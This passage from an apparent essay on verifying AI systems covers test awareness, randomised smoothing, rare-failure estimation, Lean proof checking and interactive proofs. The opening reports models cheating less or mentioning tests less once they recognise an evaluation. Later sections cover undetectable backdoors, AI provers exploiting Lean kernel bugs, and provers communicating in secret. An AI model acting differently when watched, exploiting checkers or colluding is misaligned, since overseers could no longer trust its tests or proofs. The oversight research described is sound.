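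The evidence on whether test awareness changes behaviour is mixed. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators used internal signals to link test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

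In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

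Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved success rates in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. An overseer therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed margin to the measured failure rate.

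Checking whether models mention the test doesn't solve the problem either. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model could be less aware of being tested, or it could just mention it less often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. Realistic tests are a more promising remedy. In simulated deployments run by Williams and colleagues, models showed signs of awareness about as often as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests.

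### Randomised smoothing

The overseer can avoid some of these difficulties by supplying the randomness itself. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do this for image classifiers. They add random noise to every pixel value of an image, run the classifier on many noisy copies, and return the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has probability p, greater than one half, then no change to the image smaller than

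R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-curve value stays below with probability p.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image moves the cloud. In the worst case, the classifier gives a different label to everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement. If a fraction p of the cloud lies on the near side, the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre, and the label keeps its majority until the centre has moved that far.

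In an example with σ = 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, if the overseer has established that p is at least 0.9, then R is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The overseer has to estimate p from the sample. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives p ≥ 1 − 6.9/100,000 at 99.9% confidence, which makes R about 1.9.

Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against any change smaller than 0.5. At the time, no other method could certify anything useful on ImageNet. A change of 0.5 could shift a single pixel value by half its full range, or shift all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input by a third of one brightness level each.

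The method treats the classifier as a black box, so a large network is no harder to certify than a small one, though it takes more compute to run. The trials are independent because the overseer draws the noise. Each certificate applies to one specific image, so the overseer doesn't have to predict which images will turn up. But the guarantee covers the classifier's majority vote under noise, not the original classifier, so the operator has to run the classifier many times on every input in deployment too.

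Text has no direct equivalent of making pixels slightly brighter. SmoothLLM, a defence that Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's replies are harmful. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once enough of its characters change. That is plausible for strings of gibberish found by computer search, but a persuasive story can still work with a few typos. Isha Chaudhary and colleagues certify language models more directly. They define a distribution of prompts, such as a question with randomly chosen opening text, sample from it, and compute confidence limits on the rate of bad answers. These limits are valid for the chosen distribution, but the overseer still has to argue that it resembles real use.

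### Failures too rare to sample

An overseer who knows which inputs are likely to cause failures can estimate the failure rate with far fewer samples. Suppose a system fails only when a random six-digit code is 000000, which happens once in a million times. If the overseer makes each digit 0 half the time, that code will come up once in 64 tries on average. The overseer then corrects for the biased sampling by counting each hit as 64 millionths of a failure, so the estimate averages one in a million. This technique, called importance sampling, needs thousands of runs here, while plain sampling needs millions.

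*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a small transformer's top choice for the next token would be one particular, very unlikely token. Two of the methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that favour the target token. Another, called QLD, splits each recorded set of the model's internal signals into a part that pushes towards the target and a remainder. It then joins every part to every remainder, which turns 10,000 recordings into 100 million combinations. In one set of results, importance sampling had average errors of 2.2 to 3.3 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.8 to 4.9 for QLD and 6.5 to 6.9 for a constant guess.

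Both approaches can go wrong at the lowest probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous kind of error. QLD tends to overestimate because it treats the two parts as independent and so includes combinations that the model would rarely or never produce.

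Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one case in ten passes each of nine stages, the overall rate is one in a billion. The method keeps the internal signals that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, raises the threshold and repeats. It had less bias than QLD and usually did better when over- and underestimates were penalized equally. QLD could still do better when underestimates were penalized more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit. The new method relies on a fitted model of which internal signals are typical, so it gives an estimate, not a guaranteed upper limit.

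Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study broader behaviours, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Even if a model behaves well when tested on a prompt, it has some probability of misbehaving on it, and that probability is more informative than a single pass or fail. The highest such probability in a sample of prompts rises in a regular way as the sample grows. By extending this trend, they could forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

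A forecast like this assumes that the worst inputs follow the same trend as less harmful ones, but inputs that trigger a deliberately planted fault may not. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can plant faults that no efficient black-box test will detect. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures are possible, which nobody has proved or refuted.

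### Estimating from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to estimate failure rates from a network's weights. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe only if three safeguards fail on the same input, and each fails on one input in 1,000. Tens of thousands of tests are enough to estimate each safeguard's failure rate, but confirming a joint rate of one in a billion would take billions of runs of the whole system. The joint rate is one in a billion if the failures are independent, but one in 1,000 if all three safeguards fail on the same inputs.

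ARC's heuristic arguments formalise this kind of reasoning. In a heuristic argument, one presumes that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, and then revises the estimate. Unlike a proof, such an argument can be overturned by a connection nobody had noticed.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. This goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* explains that an algorithm that exploits the network's structure should be able to estimate whatever random sampling can, at least as well. So far, the theoretical work has concentrated on simple networks with random weights. ARC also has fairly general methods that compete with sampling on averages of random products, a class that includes several different estimation problems.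 Trained networks are harder because training creates the kind of connections that an independence assumption misses.

In the long term, ARC hopes to build an estimator of how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate during this training, since training against a flawed estimate can lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

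ARC's no-coincidence conjecture concerns whether structural explanations always exist. For example, a reversible circuit might map 30-bit strings to 30-bit strings. About a million of the possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, about 1,000 of those would produce outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 10^445. If none do, there is presumably a reason in how the circuit is built.

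The conjecture is that such reasons can always be written down briefly and checked by a polynomial-time verifier, which takes a circuit and a short piece of advice. For every circuit with the surprising property, some advice makes the verifier accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does. Acceptance is weaker than a proof because the verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property. The conjecture could therefore hold even if, as most researchers expect, some safe networks have no short proof of safety. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) states a version for neural networks and takes no position on whether it is true.

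### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that the limits of testing apply to all verification. The trilemma is the claim that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, and one of its two supports is a theorem called the statistical barrier. The proof runs as follows:

1. A tractable verifier has time for only a limited number of queries, so it leaves some inputs untested.
2. Some safe system and some unsafe system give the same answers to all those queries, so the verifier must reach the same verdict on both.
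3. A sound verifier can't approve the unsafe system. It therefore rejects the safe one as well, and isn't complete.

For the system with a single threshold θ, no matter where a verifier places its n queries, some required standard will make it reject a range of passing systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. For example, if it places nine queries at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and the standard is θ ≤ 0.05, it must reject every passing system with θ above 0.

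Step 2 requires that the verifier learn about the system only through queries. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and a verifier that can read θ needs no queries. The theorem therefore fails in its own example when the verifier has white-box access.

Agarwal's claim that the barrier would remain even if P equalled NP has the same gap. If P equalled NP, a verifier that reads the weights could check any ReLU network against linear constraints in polynomial time, without querying the untested inputs.

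The trilemma still holds for these networks if P and NP differ, and it holds unconditionally for Turing-complete systems. In both cases it follows from the complexity and undecidability results alone. The statistical barrier matters only for a verifier with black-box access.

Even then, random queries can do much better if the specification concerns a rate, as in the threshold example. On 10,000 random inputs, a system with θ = 0.04 outputs 0 about 400 times and one with θ = 0.06 about 600 times, while chance moves these counts by only about 20. The verifier can therefore distinguish the two with very high confidence, though it gives up strict soundness. Values of θ very close to 0.05 require many more queries. Agarwal accepts such statistical assurance as one of the achievable compromises.

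Agarwal also tested a trained network with two inputs and 32 hidden ReLU units. Interval analysis proved the required property on at most 49% of the region. The shortfall reflects loose bounds rather than the statistical barrier Agarwal attributes it to, because interval analysis uses the network's weights and makes no queries. A network of this size has at most 529 linear regions, so an overseer could settle the question exactly by solving one small linear program per region.

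## Checking proofs supplied by a stronger system

An overseer who can't find a proof may still be able to check one supplied by a prover. The prover can be the system's developer, another AI or the system itself, and the overseer doesn't have to trust it. This works when checking the prover's evidence, called a certificate, takes much less effort or skill than producing it.

### Checking an answer without repeating the work

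A matrix is a table of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, which is a trillion for n = 10,000. Suppose an untrusted computer returns a matrix C as the product of A and B. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that takes far less work than multiplying again:

1. Pick a random list r of n entries, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. Separately, multiply C by r. Each of these three steps takes n² multiplications.
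3. Accept C if the two final lists agree, and reject it otherwise.

A correct C always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most one half. To see why, suppose C has a wrong entry in column j, and fix every entry of r except the j-th. Switching the j-th entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two final lists in the row containing the error, so the lists can agree in that row for at most one of the two values.

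For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the claimed product C has 51 in place of 50, the list r = (1, 0) misses the error, because A(Br) and Cr both equal (19, 43). But r = (0, 1) reveals it, because A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51). The probability that a wrong C passes 20 rounds with fresh random lists is below one in a million. For n = 10,000, those rounds take 6 billion multiplications, less than a hundredth of the number needed to compute the product by the standard method.

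Estimates of a failure rate depend on how well the test inputs match real use. Freivalds' bound depends only on the overseer's own random choices, so it holds for every wrong C, even one an adversary designed, as long as the adversary can't predict r.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory of program checking in 1989. Their checker receives a program and one input. It can run the program on that input and others, but it never examines the program's code. The checker almost certainly accepts the program's answer to the given input if the program is correct on every input, and almost certainly rejects that answer if it is wrong.

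Their method can check an answer that comes with no evidence, such as the claim that two graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker picks G or H at random, relabels its points at random, and runs the program to test whether the new graph is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the checker picked G. If they are isomorphic, the new graph does not reveal which one the checker picked, so the program's answer matches the choice only half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce the chance of a missed error to less than one in a million.

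On some tasks, language models also tend to be better at checking answers than at finding them. *Networks of Networks* (2024) gave GPT-4o products of two three-digit primes. The model found the factors 3.7% of the time but judged proposed factors correctly about 90% of the time. Combining ten attempts with a judge raised the success rate to 36.6%. The same design helped with exam questions in algebra and logic but not in geography, where judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. A judge that is right 90% of the time is still a weak safeguard, and here the overseer can check more reliably by multiplying the factors.

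### Code that comes with a proof

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied proof checking to programs from untrusted sources. For example, an operating system may have to run outside code and need a guarantee that the code never reads memory it isn't allowed to read.

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lists what the code may do.
2. The producer writes the code and a proof that it obeys the policy, including an invariant for each loop.
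3. The receiver works through the code mechanically and derives a formula that, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
4. The receiver checks that the supplied proof establishes this formula, and then runs the code with no further checks.

For example, a loop might add up ten numbers stored at positions 0 to 9, reading a number only if the position is below 10. The producer supplies the invariant "the position is between 0 and 10". The receiver checks that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that every read therefore stays within the list. This leaves the hard part of induction, finding invariants, to the producer.

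The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the code. If someone alters the code on the way, the formula to be proved changes too. The receiver rejects the altered code unless the proof still proves the new formula, in which case the code is safe. However, the receiver also rejects safe code if its producer couldn't find a proof.

### Why the checker can stay small

Proof assistants such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle do the same for mathematics in general. Each has a kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid. A formal proof spells out every step, and the kernel checks each step against a short, fixed list of rules. One rule, for example, allows a proof to go from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The check depends only on whether the rules allow a step, not on why the author chose it.

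This is the central step of the proof about the doubling program, written in Lean:

```
theorem total_stays_even (total n : Int)
    (h : total % 2 = 0) :
    (total + 2 * n) % 2 = 0 := by
  omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if an integer leaves no remainder when divided by 2, it still leaves none after we add twice any other integer. The proof is the single word `omega`, which calls a program that searches for proofs about whole numbers. That program could have bugs, but the kernel checks every proof it finds, so its bugs can't make a false statement pass. An AI model can also write the proof, and the kernel would check it in the same way.

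The size of the kernel doesn't depend on the author's skill, because a brilliant author chooses better steps but each one still has to follow the same rules. A longer proof does take more time and memory to check. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove the theorem, with 29,500 intermediate results. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and experts spent months verifying it.

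The kernel can have bugs, though, and so can whatever it runs on. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, sunshowers (2026) calls the part that no machine has checked the "trusted computing base", and argues that Lean's users are well protected because several people have written separate kernels. On this view, a false proof is extremely unlikely to pass all of them.

Recent bugs in Lean suggest a little more caution. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian) quotes the developers' account of a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar produced with the help of AI and published in July 2026. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, which the developers fixed an hour after receiving a report. Lean (2026) notes that a separate kernel, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit it and a different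 bug in nanoda at the same time. The developers later fixed another bug that had also let a false proof past both kernels, though they believe a third kernel, lean4lean, would have caught it.

Lean also lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which bypasses part of the kernel's work and requires trusting the compiler as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits this with a function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme input, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole text. This contradiction can be used to "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, and the list for this one includes an extra entry for the compiled code.

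Bugs like these matter more when the prover is a capable AI that might look for them than when it is a mathematician who wants a true theorem. The overseer can run several kernels, reject proofs that use unexpected axioms, and recheck old proofs whenever someone repairs a kernel. These precautions apply to every proof, so the overseer doesn't need new ones for each more capable prover.

### What people still had to check in the refutation of ETH

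AI systems found the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, and they also wrote the formal proofs. Lean checked every step, though hardly anyone understood the argument. Anthropic's paper on the archive Hexagon carries a label that gives the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

Lean established that the theorem in each file follows from the axioms. People still had to confirm that the theorem correctly expresses "ETH is false". The file has to define 3-SAT, algorithms and running time, and an error in any of these definitions could make the theorem worthless. For example, the statement must require a single algorithm for all formulas. If it allowed a different algorithm for each formula, it would be trivially true, because each algorithm could just print the right answer for its formula. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*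 (Popular AI, 2026) adds that reviewers had to look at the axioms and the other files the proof depends on.

Comparing OpenAI's Lean file with its paper showed that the exponent of the running time has a factor of log log n in the paper but (log log n)² in the Lean theorem. This makes the theorem slightly weaker, but it still refutes ETH. Szeider read the Lean statement within a day of the announcement and concluded that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound.

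Anthropic kept the file containing its formal statement short so that a reader could compare it with the paper, but at first only AI models had made that comparison. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers. The article's title is misleading about the proof itself, which was checked by Lean's kernel, not just by copies of Claude. Those copies reviewed the proof and also checked that its formal statement matched the paper, and only this match had to be taken on trust.

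Another difference is that both formal proofs count steps on an idealised machine, whereas the papers give running times for something closer to an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed this out on the day of the announcement, and by 6 November he had reported machine checks that connect the two. The gap was unlikely to affect the refutation, because standard models of computation can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, and even squaring or cubing these running times would leave the exponent growing more slowly than n. Toledo still describes the match between Lean's definition of ETH and the textbook definition as "a reading, not a theorem". A kernel cannot check that match because the textbook definition is in English.

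OpenAI also asked Ryan Williams of MIT to organise an examination, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed ETH. In a *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, they invited colleagues to take part, and they have proposed an online meeting before the end of 2026. Much of their task is to explain the result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as a kind of raw research data that experts have yet to turn into understanding. Fortnow, on Computational Complexity, recommends starting with a simpler proof by Ryan O'Donnell. A proof in ordinary mathematical language also independently supports the formal statement, because its author has to work from the usual definition of ETH.

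Human checkers can also miss errors. According to Novaknown, László Babai's fast algorithm for graph isomorphism went unchallenged for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it. Babai then repaired the argument.

### Does machine checking only move the trust?

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, doubt that machine-written proofs can help people evaluate AI systems they no longer understand. They argue that the proofs themselves would then need to be verified. If a proof is short enough to inspect, people could have checked an informal version. If it is too long, people have to trust the AI system they were trying to evaluate.

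The second half of this argument is mistaken because it treats a formal proof as a single thing to trust or distrust. An overseer depends on three separate things:

| Part | Size | Why the overseer can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Small, and the same for every proof | Many people have examined it, and independent versions exist |
| Statement | As long as the claim and its definitions require | A person who knows the subject has read it |
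| Proof | Up to millions of lines | The kernel has checked it |

If the AI system wrote only the proof, the overseer doesn't have to trust it, because the kernel has checked the proof. But the overseer does have to trust the AI if it also wrote the statement being proved and nobody else has read that statement.

Marro and colleagues are right to warn that the specification, the statement to be proved, may be wrong. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Claude wrote a proof of over 100,000 lines in three weeks for the proof assistant Isabelle. The theorem belongs to financial mathematics, and Traytel, a computer scientist, says he knows almost nothing about that field. He can still rely on the proof, but the main theorem is complicated to state, and someone from the field has to confirm that the formal version matches the original. The same task arises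 on a larger scale in Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. Lean's kernel has checked the proofs, but humans still need to verify that the formal statements match the papers.

Marro and colleagues also object that proof assistants need extensive human guidance for anything difficult, but this is out of date. Armstrong (2026) reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that translating research mathematics into Lean went from possible to easy within six months. He and his collaborators formalised a well-known theorem about the equations of fluid flow in about 48 hours, in 414,000 lines. Traytel's instructions to Claude amounted to a request to formalise the paper, many encouragements to continue, and an occasional suggestion to look through an existing library of proofs.

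They also object that many important tasks are hard to formalise. Faster proof-writing doesn't help with this, because the kernel has nothing to check until somebody can write the statement to be proved.

### From one answer to every output

The formal proofs about ETH, like most certificates from AI systems, provide instance verification. They are not evidence that the same model would behave well with access to a bank account.

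Researchers have trained models to supply such certificates routinely. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues define a self-proving model as one that, for most inputs from a given distribution, gives a correct answer and convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier must be sound on every input, meaning that any model, however skilled or dishonest, has only a small probability of getting it to accept a wrong answer. The definition also allows the verifier to question the model over several rounds.

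"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" describes a small transformer trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 42 and 30, the model can prove that the answer is 6 by also supplying −2 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that 42 × (−2) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any common divisor of 42 and 30 must divide the left side, so it must also divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. After training on examples of accepted proofs, the model proved its answer about 60% of the time. This rose to 96% when the examples included the intermediate steps of the calculation. Unproved answers are harmless if the operator discards them, but the operator still knows nothing about the model's behaviour on other tasks.

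A certificate can also cover everything a system does, as proof-carrying code does for a whole program. Until recently this took a great deal of work. In 2009, the developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, finished proving that its 8,700 lines of C match their specification, after about 20 person-years of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs concern the compiled code, so a user doesn't have to trust the compiler.

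This method suits ordinary software because people can state precisely what a library must never do, and because programmers usually have reasons to think their code works that a proof can follow. Learned systems often lack both a precise specification and such reasons. Nobody has written a formal statement of "never deceives its user" that a kernel could apply to a network's weights, and even a perfect proof can establish only the formal statement being proved.

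Even when people can state a property exactly, someone still has to find a proof of manageable length. In the small network with output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), one inequality proves that the output never exceeds 1.5. For a larger network, the certificate could list every case that branch and bound considered, along with the bound that settles it, and a simple program could check the arithmetic. But such a list can grow exponentially, and some safe networks probably have no short certificate in any format.

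Even when a claim has a proof, the proof's length can depend heavily on the format. One example is the claim that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that every proof of this claim is exponentially long in resolution, a simple proof system on which many SAT solvers rely. Proofs of polynomial length exist in a system that allows reasoning with linear inequalities, because the inequalities can be used to count the pigeons and compare the total with the number of holes.

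When nobody can find a certificate for a learned system, an overseer can sometimes have the system write a program that can be verified. For example, the operator of a chemical plant can ask a model for a small control program and a proof that the program never opens two particular valves at once, instead of letting the model control the plant directly. The operator then checks the proof and installs only the program, so the model, which may be huge and untrustworthy, is not connected to the valves.

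## Questioning stronger systems: interactive proofs and debate

Some true claims, including the safety of certain networks, probably have no certificate short enough to check. An overseer can still sometimes verify such a claim by asking the prover a series of unpredictable questions. Each answer commits the prover to a new statement, which the next question tests.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined this kind of exchange, the interactive proof, in 1985. The verifier runs in polynomial time and can toss coins, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. They exchange messages about a claim, and then the verifier accepts or rejects it. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

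- If the claim is true, some prover gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least 2/3.
- If the claim is false, no prover gets the verifier to accept it with probability above 1/3, whatever strategy it uses.

Repeating the exchange with fresh coin tosses and taking a majority vote brings both kinds of error close to zero. As in Freivalds' test, the remaining chance of accepting a false claim depends only on the verifier's own coin tosses. Blum and Kannan's test for non-isomorphic graphs works as an interactive proof if a prover answers in place of the program.

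The verifier's coin tosses are essential because a prover who could predict every question could write down the whole conversation in advance, and that transcript would serve as an ordinary certificate.

### The sum-check protocol

Many interactive proofs are built on the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. It checks a claim about the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of zeros and ones. Take the polynomial g(a, b) = a + 2ab over the integers modulo 101, where only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the sum is 4. Anyone can add four numbers, but a polynomial in 100 variables would have 2^100 of them. The protocol gets by with one short round per variable:

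1. The prover claims that the sum is 4.
2. The prover sends a polynomial in a alone, which should be g(a, 0) + g(a, 1) = a + 3a = 4a. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum, and 0 + 4 is indeed 4.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, here 5. The polynomial gives 20 at a = 5, so the prover is now committed to the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
4. The prover sends a polynomial in b alone, which should be g(5, b) = 5 + 10b. The verifier checks that 5 + 15 = 20.
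5. The verifier picks a second random number, here 3. The polynomial gives 35, so the prover is committed to g(5, 3) = 35. The verifier works out 5 + 2 × 5 × 3 = 35 and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 7. The correct polynomial 4a would fail the first check, because 0 + 4 is not 7. The prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 2 + 3a.

| Step | True claim: 4 | False claim: 7 |
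|---|---|---|
| First polynomial | 4a | 2 + 3a |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Its value at the challenge 5 | 20 | 17 |
| Second polynomial | 5 + 10b | 5 + 7b |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 15 = 20 | 5 + 12 = 17 |
| Its value at the challenge 3 | 35 | 26 |
| The verifier's own value of g(5, 3) | 35, so it accepts | 35, so it rejects |

The false claim passes every check except the last, which the prover can pass only with a lucky challenge. The verifier accepts only polynomials of the right degree, here straight lines, and two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible challenges. The lines 2 + 3a and 4a agree only at a = 2. If the verifier had picked 2, the prover would have been left with a true claim and could have answered honestly from then on. The second round gives the prover one more such chance, so a false claim is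 accepted with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

The limit is nd/p for n variables, degree at most d in each, and a prime p in place of 101. For 100 variables, degree 3 and the prime 2^127 − 1, the limit is below one in 10^35.

The prover must not know the challenges in advance. If it knew that the first would be 5, it could send 69 + 71a. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add to 209, which is 7 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is 424, or 20 modulo 101, which is the correct value. The prover could then answer every later challenge honestly, and the verifier would accept the false sum.

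### From sums to safety and delegated computation

A sum can express a safety claim. If we replace "not x" in a logical formula with 1 − x, and "x and y" with xy, the formula becomes a polynomial that equals 1 on inputs that satisfy it and 0 on all others. The polynomial's sum over all inputs is therefore the number of inputs that satisfy the formula. If the formula describes bad inputs to a network, a sum of zero means the network has none, provided the prime is larger than the number of possible inputs. A prover can therefore convince a polynomial-time verifier that a network is safe even if no short certificate exists.

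In 1990, Adi Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Conversely, a computer with that much memory can compute the best possible prover's chance of success in any interactive proof. Therefore IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE.

The theorem sets no limit on the prover's computation. To write down the first polynomial for a network with 100 input bits, a prover with no better method has to sum over the 2^99 settings of the other bits. No existing system can do that, even one far more skilled than its overseer.

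In practice an overseer often wants only to know that a stronger computer carried out a particular calculation correctly. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed a protocol for this in 2008. Its honest prover needs only polynomial time, and its verifier can be far weaker. They write the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. Each value in one layer is a sum over values in the layer below, so sum-check can turn a claim about the output into a claim about a random combination of values one layer down. Repeating this eventually produces a claim about the input, which the verifier can check alone because it has the input. The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but hardly at all with the width of the layers.

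Neural networks have few layers, which suits this method, but their weights count as part of the input. Reading every weight once takes at least about as much work as producing one token, so the overseer saves effort only by checking many tokens together. A successful check shows that the provider ran the stated network on the stated input, but not that the output is safe.

### Confirming that a program halts

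Two provers can convince a verifier of more than one prover can, if they cannot communicate. The verifier questions them separately, as a detective questions two suspects, and compares their answers. Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved in 2020 how far this goes when the provers share entangled particles, whose measured values can be correlated in ways that no shared list of answers can reproduce. For any program, a polynomial-time verifier can generate questions for two such provers with the following result:

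- If the program halts, some pair of provers always convinces the verifier.
- If it never halts, no pair convinces the verifier with probability above one half.

The theorem is written MIP* = RE. MIP* is the class of problems that a verifier can settle by questioning several entangled provers. RE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a search will eventually confirm, and the halting problem is among the hardest of them.

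This does not contradict the undecidability of halting, because the provers, not the verifier, have to know whether the program halts, perhaps because they ran it. If they fail to convince the verifier, the program may never halt, or it may halt and these provers were not good enough. No algorithm can tell these cases apart by calculating how well the best possible provers would do, because it would also solve the halting problem. For the same reason, there is no computable limit on how much entanglement the provers may need.

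Under the theorem, provers can confirm in a short interview that a program eventually acts unsafely, even if the violation comes after an astronomical number of steps. But no protocol of this kind can confirm safety for every safe program, which is also true of a search for violations. Confirming a violation this way also depends on keeping the provers apart, so an overseer questioning two AI systems on the same network of computers would have to rule out hidden communication between them.

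### The permanent

The permanent of a square table of numbers is easy to define but apparently very hard to compute. It is the sum of the products from every possible way of choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them, which gives 4 − 6 = −2. That difference in signs makes the determinant easy to compute, even for large tables.

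In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of this conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026. It means that no circuit of additions, multiplications and constants computes the permanent of an n × n table with a number of operations polynomial in n (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) and OpenAI's gives exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)), where Ω hides a constant factor. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method takes. The theorem does not cover programs that work on the individual bits of the numbers, though most researchers expect the permanent to be hard for those too.

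A verifier who cannot compute a large permanent can still check one by questioning a prover. Lund and colleagues showed how:

1. The permanent equals the sum of each entry in the first row times the permanent of the smaller table that remains after deleting that entry's row and column. The prover states the n smaller permanents, and the verifier checks that they give the claimed total.
2. Checking all n of them in the same way would lead to an explosion of cases. The verifier instead forms a single table whose entries are polynomials in x, chosen so that it equals the first smaller table at x = 1, the second at x = 2, and so on. The permanent of this table is a polynomial in x of degree at most (n − 1)², and the prover sends it.
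3. The verifier checks that the polynomial gives the n stated values, picks a random x, and continues with the one smaller table that results.

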